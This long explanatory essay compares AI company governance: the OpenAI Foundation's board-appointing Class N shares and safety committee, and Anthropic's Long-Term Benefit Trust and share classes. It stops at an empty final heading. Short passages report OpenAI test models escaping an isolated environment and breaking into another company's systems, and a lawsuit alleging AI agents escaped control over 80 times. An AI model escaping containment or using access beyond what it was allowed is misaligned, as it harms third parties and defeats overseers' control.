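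Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's directors that counted past service, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two directors appointed by the owner. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair who would choose the other directors. In early 2026, the departed directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

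### Two readings of the dispute

Fried and Reiter treat Ben & Jerry's as a warning for AI companies. They call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that they harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since the ice cream stayed on sale in the territories. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a trust appoints a majority of the board but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can vote to end that power.

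Fried told Fortune that the risk of removal keeps guardians in check because "they can't go too far" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). But investors' power to remove guardians also makes it easier to overrule them when they are right. Fried and Reiter accept that this makes the guardians less able to carry out their mission, though they doubt that investors would remove guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger.

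The case rests on three companies, one of which has had no crisis, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, finds a different weakness in the Ben & Jerry's arrangement, arguing that the two-tier structure exposed the company's mission to an unchecked parent with different motives. The events fit this reading at least as well. The board could make an announcement, but it lost because the owner controlled more of the company. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business, and Magnum could rewrite the bylaws.

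Under both readings, it is unclear whom the directors represented. Unilever had agreed to the board's powers in the sale contract, but neither the company's customers nor the people affected by its decisions had chosen the directors or could replace them. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals." That would be a larger problem at an AI company, where a board might decide which risks the public runs. Fried and Reiter also doubt that a careful board at one or two AI companies would help society much, because competitors would pursue the profitable projects it rejected. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior researchers who left OpenAI after the 2023 crisis, founded their own AI companies, and Gioino notes that neither gave their company mission guardians.

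## The OpenAI Foundation: a large stake and the power to appoint the board

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT, and it alone appoints that company's board. Its stake gives it a large claim on the company's money, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's were protecting a company that someone else owned.

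The Foundation is the renamed nonprofit that started OpenAI in 2015. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit from the business. A public benefit corporation would run everything, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could challenge the plan in court under charity law.

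Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the finances, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI also had leverage, since its executives had talked of leaving California if the restructuring failed, according to a Wall Street Journal story recounted in Obsolete. Altman, however, said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a 27 percent stake.

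On October 28, 2025, both attorneys general announced that they would not object. A statement from Jennings and a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out their conditions, which are largely the same.

### What the Foundation owns

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held a little more. Employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent or so, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A tenfold rise in the share price triggers the Foundation's warrant. Based on the valuation at the time, that rise would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. The Information reported that the Foundation could then receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

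At the end of 2025, the Foundation held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. The second figure is presumably the value of the warrant, though outsiders can't tell from it how many shares the warrant covers.

In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. That valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, so the Foundation's 26 percent stake rose to about $190 billion. If investors received newly issued shares for the whole $122 billion, the stake then fell to 22.3 percent of the company.

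Some critics think the Foundation should have received far more. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued shortly before the deal closed that a fair price would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The argument was based partly on the nonprofit's old right to profits above the caps and partly on its control, which Mowshowitz valued at 20 to 40 percent of the company by itself, since buyers usually pay extra for the power to run a business. But the Foundation kept some of its control, and the more it kept, the weaker the second part of the argument is.

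### The first grants

The Foundation began by committing $25 billion, with no timetable, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," meaning technical ways to reduce harm from AI. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

Not For Private Gain calls this slow. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, which on $190 billion would be $9.5 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and most of its wealth is stock in a company that has not yet listed its shares. Altman's forecasts make the pace harder to defend. In August 2026 he told Time that OpenAI expected to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence by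 the end of the year. If that is right, money that arrives in the 2040s will be too late to help people adjust.

The Foundation's directors choose who receives its money, and their choices could affect OpenAI's sales. Research that finds dangerous faults in AI models might embarrass the company, while job training in ChatGPT would bring it customers. Not For Private Gain also asks why the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a program that helps American workers adapt to AI, when Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic appeared to be contributing from their corporate budgets. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid for the program itself, the Foundation has saved the company money.

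### Class N shares

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. It works like the trustees' share in the 100-share company, except that Class N elects every director rather than three out of five. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds these shares. Even if its financial stake fell from 26 percent to 5 percent, it would still appoint the whole board.

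Shareholders can also remove directors by a vote. Not For Private Gain points to a provision in the company's charter that allows this with a two-thirds majority, as long as shareholders other than the Foundation remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. In October 2025, those other shareholders held 74 percent of the stock. If votes followed ownership, holders of about nine-tenths of that stock, including Microsoft, would have had to vote for removal. If the Foundation sold shares to pay for grants until it held only 10 percent, about three-quarters of the other stock would be enough. The Foundation could appoint a like-minded replacement each time, but directors might still become wary of annoying investors.

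The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some shares of another class, Class B
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that specifically harms the Class N holder

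The list does not include everyday decisions about products, prices, contracts and lobbying. It also leaves out the sale of new shares that carry no vote on directors, so the company can dilute the Foundation's financial stake without its consent. The Foundation can influence these decisions only by replacing the directors who make them, which is a slow and drastic way to deal with a bad contract.

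This is much less than the nonprofit had before. Until 2025 it controlled the business's management, and OpenAI had promised to reserve artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's license excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. That promise is gone, and Microsoft's access now covers human-level AI. A different promise survived in weaker form. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain notes that the commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not there.

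### Decisions about safety

If testing a model for three more months before release would lose $2 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss. OpenAI's directors could not, because they must consider only the mission on safety and security. They could still vote for immediate release, perhaps because the model would cure patients sooner or because a delay would help a less careful rival. A director who privately cared about the money could use those arguments instead.

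The rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue, so nobody outside the company knows exactly how far the rule reaches. Not For Private Gain wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with a mission to benefit everyone.

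The committee has always belonged to the nonprofit's board. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The attorneys general required it to stay with the nonprofit after the restructuring, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything the directors regularly see.

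Under the memorandum, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. OpenAI must show the contract to California's attorney general, but not to the public. It also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know which decisions the company must submit to the committee for approval.

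### The board crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's board had more legal power in November 2023 than it has now. It managed the whole business, and investors had no vote on the board. On November 17, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them but giving few details.

Reuters reported three days later that some investors were considering a lawsuit, but they never needed one. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered Altman a job and told OpenAI's staff it had jobs for them too. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. If they had left, the nonprofit would still have had full legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have had almost no employees.

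Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board, which Bret Taylor chaired. No court ruling or shareholder vote had gone against the directors.

The directors may have lost partly because they surprised the staff and never made a public case that anyone could assess. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a committee halted one model because of a specific danger and explained why. Some employees might support that decision, and delaying a product is a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive.

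But the employees and Microsoft won because they could take the business elsewhere, not because of the merits of the case, and they could do so again. The Foundation would also have more to lose this time. In 2023 the nonprofit had only a small ordinary stake, but now its grants depend on stock worth around $190 billion, and a mass walkout would wipe out much of that value. The stake that funds the Foundation's mission therefore also gives its directors a reason to back down.

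### How the Foundation has used its powers

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that the company delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused a delay at other times. He said nobody had pushed back. This partly provides what Rosenbacke and colleagues want from AI laboratories, a power to stop that somebody has used. Outsiders still don't know why the committee wanted the delays or how long they lasted. Because the company cooperated, the two requests are weak evidence of what would happen if its managers refused, as the staff and investors did in 2023.

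In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew of earlier warning signs. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees how the company develops its models, but supervising development requires people who can follow the work day to day.

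There is no public evidence that the Foundation has any such people. The committee's members are part-time directors. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired staff for grants and general operations but had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain could find nobody whose job was to oversee the company. The Foundation could probably fix this by asking the company for staff. The memorandum obliges the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

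Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labor differently at the same trial, testifying that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." The question was about safety research, which the Foundation does not do, so the answer may mean less than it seems to. Still, it leaves out the Foundation's power to halt a release, one of the main reasons the attorneys general accepted the deal.

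### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members are also directors of the company. Removing a company director would take six of the 11 votes, so the two members who serve only on the Foundation's board would have to persuade at least four of the directors whose performance they were judging. The Foundation's board also chooses its own new members, so nobody outside it can change the balance.

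If the nine think mainly as company directors, Class N shares have a very different effect from the one the attorneys general intended. Shareholders at most companies can replace the board. OpenAI's shareholders can remove a third of it each year, but the same nine people choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain notes that the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit. The newspaper said companies commonly use them to entrench their founders, and suggested they could help fend off a takeover by Musk.

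When the nine sit as Foundation directors, however, they legally owe loyalty to the mission and the public, not to investors, and they must take yearly training on the difference. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this duty partly makes up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce it. Directors who serve on both boards also know the company far better than outsiders would. But the duty is hard to enforce when the same people hold both roles and nobody can tell in which role they made a decision.

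The memorandum set a deadline of late October 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation to add a second director who serves only on its board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Taylor said that the appointment would strengthen the oversight of both the board and the committee.

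*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published for its first anniversary, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the July incident. The timing does look convenient, but he is one of the best-known researchers to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and the committee needed somebody who could read a technical report and argue with its conclusions. Two directors can ask awkward questions, and on the committee they can press for a delay, but the other nine can outvote them on the full board.

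The critics have a stronger case on conflicts of interest. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only employee on the company's board, and the board itself decides which directors have compromising relationships. Before Christiano arrived, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead banks that buy OpenAI's products.

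A customer can still be a good director, and bankers are useful to a company preparing to sell shares, as Dina (2026) suggests in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* by noting the two CEOs' Wall Street backgrounds. OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring, is a larger conflict. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all hold personal stakes in Cerebras, according to trial documents cited in *OpenAI Report Card*.

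OpenAI describes the arrangement as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." Even its critics think it is better than the December 2024 plan, which would have given the nonprofit no say over safety. They disagree with OpenAI mostly about whether those who hold the new powers will use them against the company's interests.

To help outsiders judge for themselves, OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to cover when the committee delayed releases, what staff it has and how directors handle their two loyalties. Without those details, the public must rely mostly on what Kolter and Taylor said in court.

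### What the attorneys general can do

The restructuring conditions require the company's senior managers to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the Foundation's directors twice a year. Disputes under the California memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. That makes it much harder to cancel than a pledge or the profit cap that OpenAI and its nonprofit agreed to drop.

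The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N shares in another way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but its right to notice does not let it block the proposal. If the Foundation's directors go ahead over its objections, the attorney general has to persuade a judge that they are violating the memorandum or the charity's purpose.

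Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Jennings and Bonta are the only people in the arrangement who had to win a public election, and their voters live in Delaware and California. Someone in Nairobi whose job or safety depends on OpenAI's decisions is a beneficiary but cannot vote for either of them or sue under the memorandum.

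Bonta has since sued OpenAI, though not over the memorandum. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, names both the Foundation and the company and accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing and has withheld details from investigators. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

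California wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, a trivial sum for a company of this size unless the court counts a very large number of violations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

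The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the state could also use against a company that no charity controls. Attorney General Bonta therefore did not need the Foundation's special powers or his own rights under the memorandum. In 2025 he agreed that the Foundation would oversee the company's safety, and a year later he sued both. If a court orders the Foundation to pay penalties, the money will come from a charity whose beneficiaries include the people the suit is meant to protect.

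### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, days before news emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August, its chief financial officer told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the powers of its Class N shares do not depend on who holds the other shares. If the listing involved a new class of stock with votes on directors, the Foundation would in most cases have to approve it. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will both survive. The contract's survival is less certain because its terms are not public.

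The listing would help outsiders in some ways. OpenAI would have to publish much more about its finances and governance, probably including the terms of the warrant. Stockholders could sue over the directors' balancing duty with a far smaller stake, because the $2 million threshold for listed companies would apply. The Foundation could also sell stock easily and spend more on grants. But public investors would watch the share price every day, and so would directors deciding whether to delay a model. The Foundation's wealth would fall whenever a committee decision lowered the share price.

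Critics want the attorneys general to act before then. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of California groups called EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta for an independent valuation of what the nonprofit is owed and a review of whether its governance protects it from conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain adds that if OpenAI gives the federal government a 5 percent stake, as it has proposed for AI companies generally, OpenAI should confirm that the shares will not come from the Foundation's holding.

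The Foundation can also end its own control, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. California would probably get 21 days' notice, since the company would be changing hands, and could go to court. The only other requirement would be six votes on the Foundation's 11-member board, where nine members are also directors of the company that would be released from the Foundation's control.

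## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: votes without a financial stake

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors but has no claim on its money. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and also owns stock worth about $190 billion. If the Trust chose directors who held back a profitable model, it would lose no money, whereas a similar decision at OpenAI could reduce the value of the stock that funds the Foundation's grants.

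Anthropic's seven founders control the other three seats. According to one reading of the company's stock market filing, they can also overrule the trustees if enough employees side with them.

### Why Anthropic gave votes to outsiders

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who had no part in it. Someone who loses savings in a fraud that a stranger commits with an AI model, for example, cannot bargain with the AI company or go elsewhere as a customer could. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale before laws caught up.

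Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could weigh the interests of people other than stockholders, but they still answered only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder," one with votes but no financial reason to want a higher share price.

Anthropic wanted the trustees for rare decisions with very large consequences. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had a reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed above everything else. Anthropic didn't expect them to intervene in everyday business or commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit usually align.

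### The design of 2023

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the original arrangement, give the fullest account of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They set it up as a purpose trust under Delaware law.

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up. If the trustees waste the money, the children can sue them. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce that aim. For charities, this is usually a state attorney general. Delaware also allows purpose trusts that are not charities, and it lets the people who create one choose who can enforce it. In 2022, the family of the founder of Patagonia, the clothing company, gave all its voting stock to a purpose trust and all the other stock to a nonprofit that receives the profits.

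Anthropic's Trust holds a special class of company stock, Class T. The trustees must use its votes to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' profits against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce this duty. Morley and colleagues don't give the required percentage, but at the November 2026 share price even 1 percent of Anthropic would cost $15 billion.

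The choice of enforcers fits poorly with the argument from externalities, because members of the public can't sue the trustees for neglecting them. Morley and colleagues mention no role for an attorney general. A large investor who cared about safety could sue, but most large investors would be more likely to sue over lost profits.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider each of them. Under the Trust's 2023 rules, they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or when the cost would clearly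 far exceed the benefit.

At first the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. The trustees also gained a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

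The same documents set out three ways to change or undo this arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also alter the Trust or its rights without any trustee's consent. Morley and colleagues describe this power as a failsafe for stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow along with the Trust's powers, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections later and thought the stakes would be higher.

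### Five classes of stock

Anthropic rebuilt much of this structure when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The terms appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and in the final prospectus given to investors. The company now has five classes of common stock and offered only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

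| Class | Who holds it | Claim on money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | Full | One per share; together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
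| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers the questions a company puts to its stockholders as a whole. At Anthropic it also fills three of the seven board seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees fill the other four through a separate right they have had since February 2026.

Ownership and voting power differ more at Anthropic than at almost any other large company. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, but their Class N shares don't count in the general vote. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to voting Class A stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the founders have roughly equal holdings. Their pledge to give away $112 billion of stock suggests that together they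 own less than a tenth of the company, yet they cast more than half of the general vote.

The founders' majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange that lists its shares. Nasdaq lets such companies opt out of some protections for outside investors, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

### Counting one vote

Suppose Anthropic has ten billion Class A shares and a group of investors runs a candidate against a sitting director for one of the three general seats. The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the total vote, or about 10.04 billion votes. If the founders' company backs the sitting director and every Class A shareholder votes for the challenger, the challenger loses by about 40 million votes.

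Selling more stock would not help the investors, because the founders' share carries a fixed percentage of the votes. If Anthropic issued another two billion Class A shares, the founders' share would rise to about 12.05 billion votes. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they couldn't change the outcome of a stockholder vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote."

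The members of the founders' company decide by majority how to vote its share, so any four of the seven founders can cast all 10.04 billion votes, and the other three can't vote their part separately. According to Wise, the members are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not among them.

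Public investors decide the outcome only if the founders deadlock. For example, three founders might back the sitting director and three the challenger, while one abstains. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the founders' votes then generally follow those of the Class A holders. If Class A holders favored the challenger by 60 to 40, the founders' votes would split the same way and the challenger would win.

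None of this affects the trustees' four seats, which don't appear on that ballot. The Class T share alone elects those directors, and it has no vote on anything else that goes to stockholders generally. According to Zinner, the final prospectus requires additional approval for one of the four seats, so the trustees may not be entirely free to fill it as they like, and they need all four seats for a majority.

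### The trustees and their directors

By late October 2026, the Trust appears to have had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil Buddy Shah has chaired the Trust since it began, when he led the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had just joined (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

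Shah is the only one left of the five trustees Anthropic chose in 2023. Paul Christiano, another of the five, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Anthropic also announced that it had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, but he no longer seems to be a trustee. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit, so the rules don't explain the turnover. Frequent changes may keep trustees from growing too close to the managers, but they also mean that few trustees know the company well.

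According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trustees had elected three of the six directors serving in early October 2026: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Anthropic didn't announce who had chosen Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

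That left one of the trustees' four seats empty, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. If the remaining board had split three to three, Dario Amodei could have decided the vote against the trustees' directors, because the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least five months, the trustees lacked the board majority they had a right to.

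The trustees' choices have also disappointed people who wanted a body focused on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. Anthropic's filing still lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees should have, but the four trustees and the three directors they elected are mostly known for their work in health, finance, foreign policy, physics and business.

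There is a reasonable defense of these choices. A director who has run a large company may be better at standing up to a chief executive than a researcher who has never sat on a board. Such a director can also ask Anthropic's own experts for technical advice. But those experts work for the managers the board is supposed to oversee, so a director who can't judge the experts' answers has to trust those managers.

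### How the trustees could stop a release

Suppose Anthropic built the model from the earlier example, whose testers want three more months at a cost of $2 billion in sales. The directors vote five to two to release it, with the three directors from the general seats and two whom the trustees elected in the majority.

The trustees can't veto the release, but they can remove the two directors who voted with the majority and elect replacements. If the new directors agree with the testers, the board can vote four to three to wait. Directors must use their own judgment and can't simply take instructions from the trustees, so the trustees would have to find people who already leaned toward caution. They would also have to replace the directors before the company released the model.

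A Wall Street Journal story, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), credited the Trust with the power to block important company decisions. The trustees may well be able to do so in practice, but the terms described in other accounts suggest they would have to act through directors. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or setting strategy.

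The trustees would also need to know about the problem in time. Under the charter that loops read, Anthropic must tell them in advance about some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a change in who owns most of the shares. An ordinary product release may not require advance notice. The trustees can request information about a release at any time, though Anthropic can withhold some of it.

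The trustees and the directors they elected are not known to have ever overruled Anthropic's managers. They may never have needed to, may have settled disagreements privately, or may have been reluctant to try. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for two delays, according to its chair's court testimony. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Altman three years earlier and asks who would get to say no when safety and profit conflict.

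Anthropic's directors face financial pressure even though the trustees have no financial stake. The company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its suppliers Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale. Some have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

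Anthropic could afford the three-month delay for now because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, well over a year's worth of those commitments. A pause that lasted a year or stopped the company from selling its best model would be much harder to afford. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, therefore urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

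### The argument that the Trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the Trust is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay from 2024, when the Trust elected only a minority of the board. The essay pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that nobody outside the company knew how many votes that would take. Anthropic often cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, but the essay argued that the company had not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

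The argument depends on how easily stockholders can abolish the Trust. If they can do so fairly easily, the trustees may avoid using their powers in any way that would provoke stockholders, and could elect directors for years without ever being independent. If the threshold for abolishing it is very high, the same power is a remedy for a disaster, such as trustees who take bribes or try to ruin the company.

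A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter, which the post's author had obtained from the state of Delaware. The charter sets a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for changing the Trust's rights. The author found nothing alarming and considered that slightly reassuring, but thought all the original concerns still stood in some form.

Later documents support some of the criticism and counter some of it. Before its 2027 deadline, Anthropic gave the trustees the promised right to elect a majority of the board, and they have used it, though slowly. The charter in force in early October 2026 was also stricter than the critics had feared. According to loops, it contained no provision for other stockholders to override the Trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent as well as a supermajority of several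 classes.

But stockholders could still have had a way to bypass the trustees. As loops points out, any mechanism for dissolving the Trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. It also had not published a separate voting agreement that might have limited which directors the trustees could elect. The Wall Street Journal was still describing the Trust's terms as undisclosed on October 22, four days before the company filed its *Form S-1*. By then, investors had put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and the Trust had been public knowledge for three years.

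Anthropic does not appear to have answered the 2024 criticism directly. The closest it has come is its 2023 explanation that an experiment may go wrong, so someone needs to be able to fix it without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority rises to make this harder as the technology becomes more dangerous. That is a good reason to have a failsafe, but Anthropic could have had one without keeping the threshold secret. Investors, employees and trustees would behave differently if the threshold were 60 percent than if it were 90.

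### Who can overrule the trustees now

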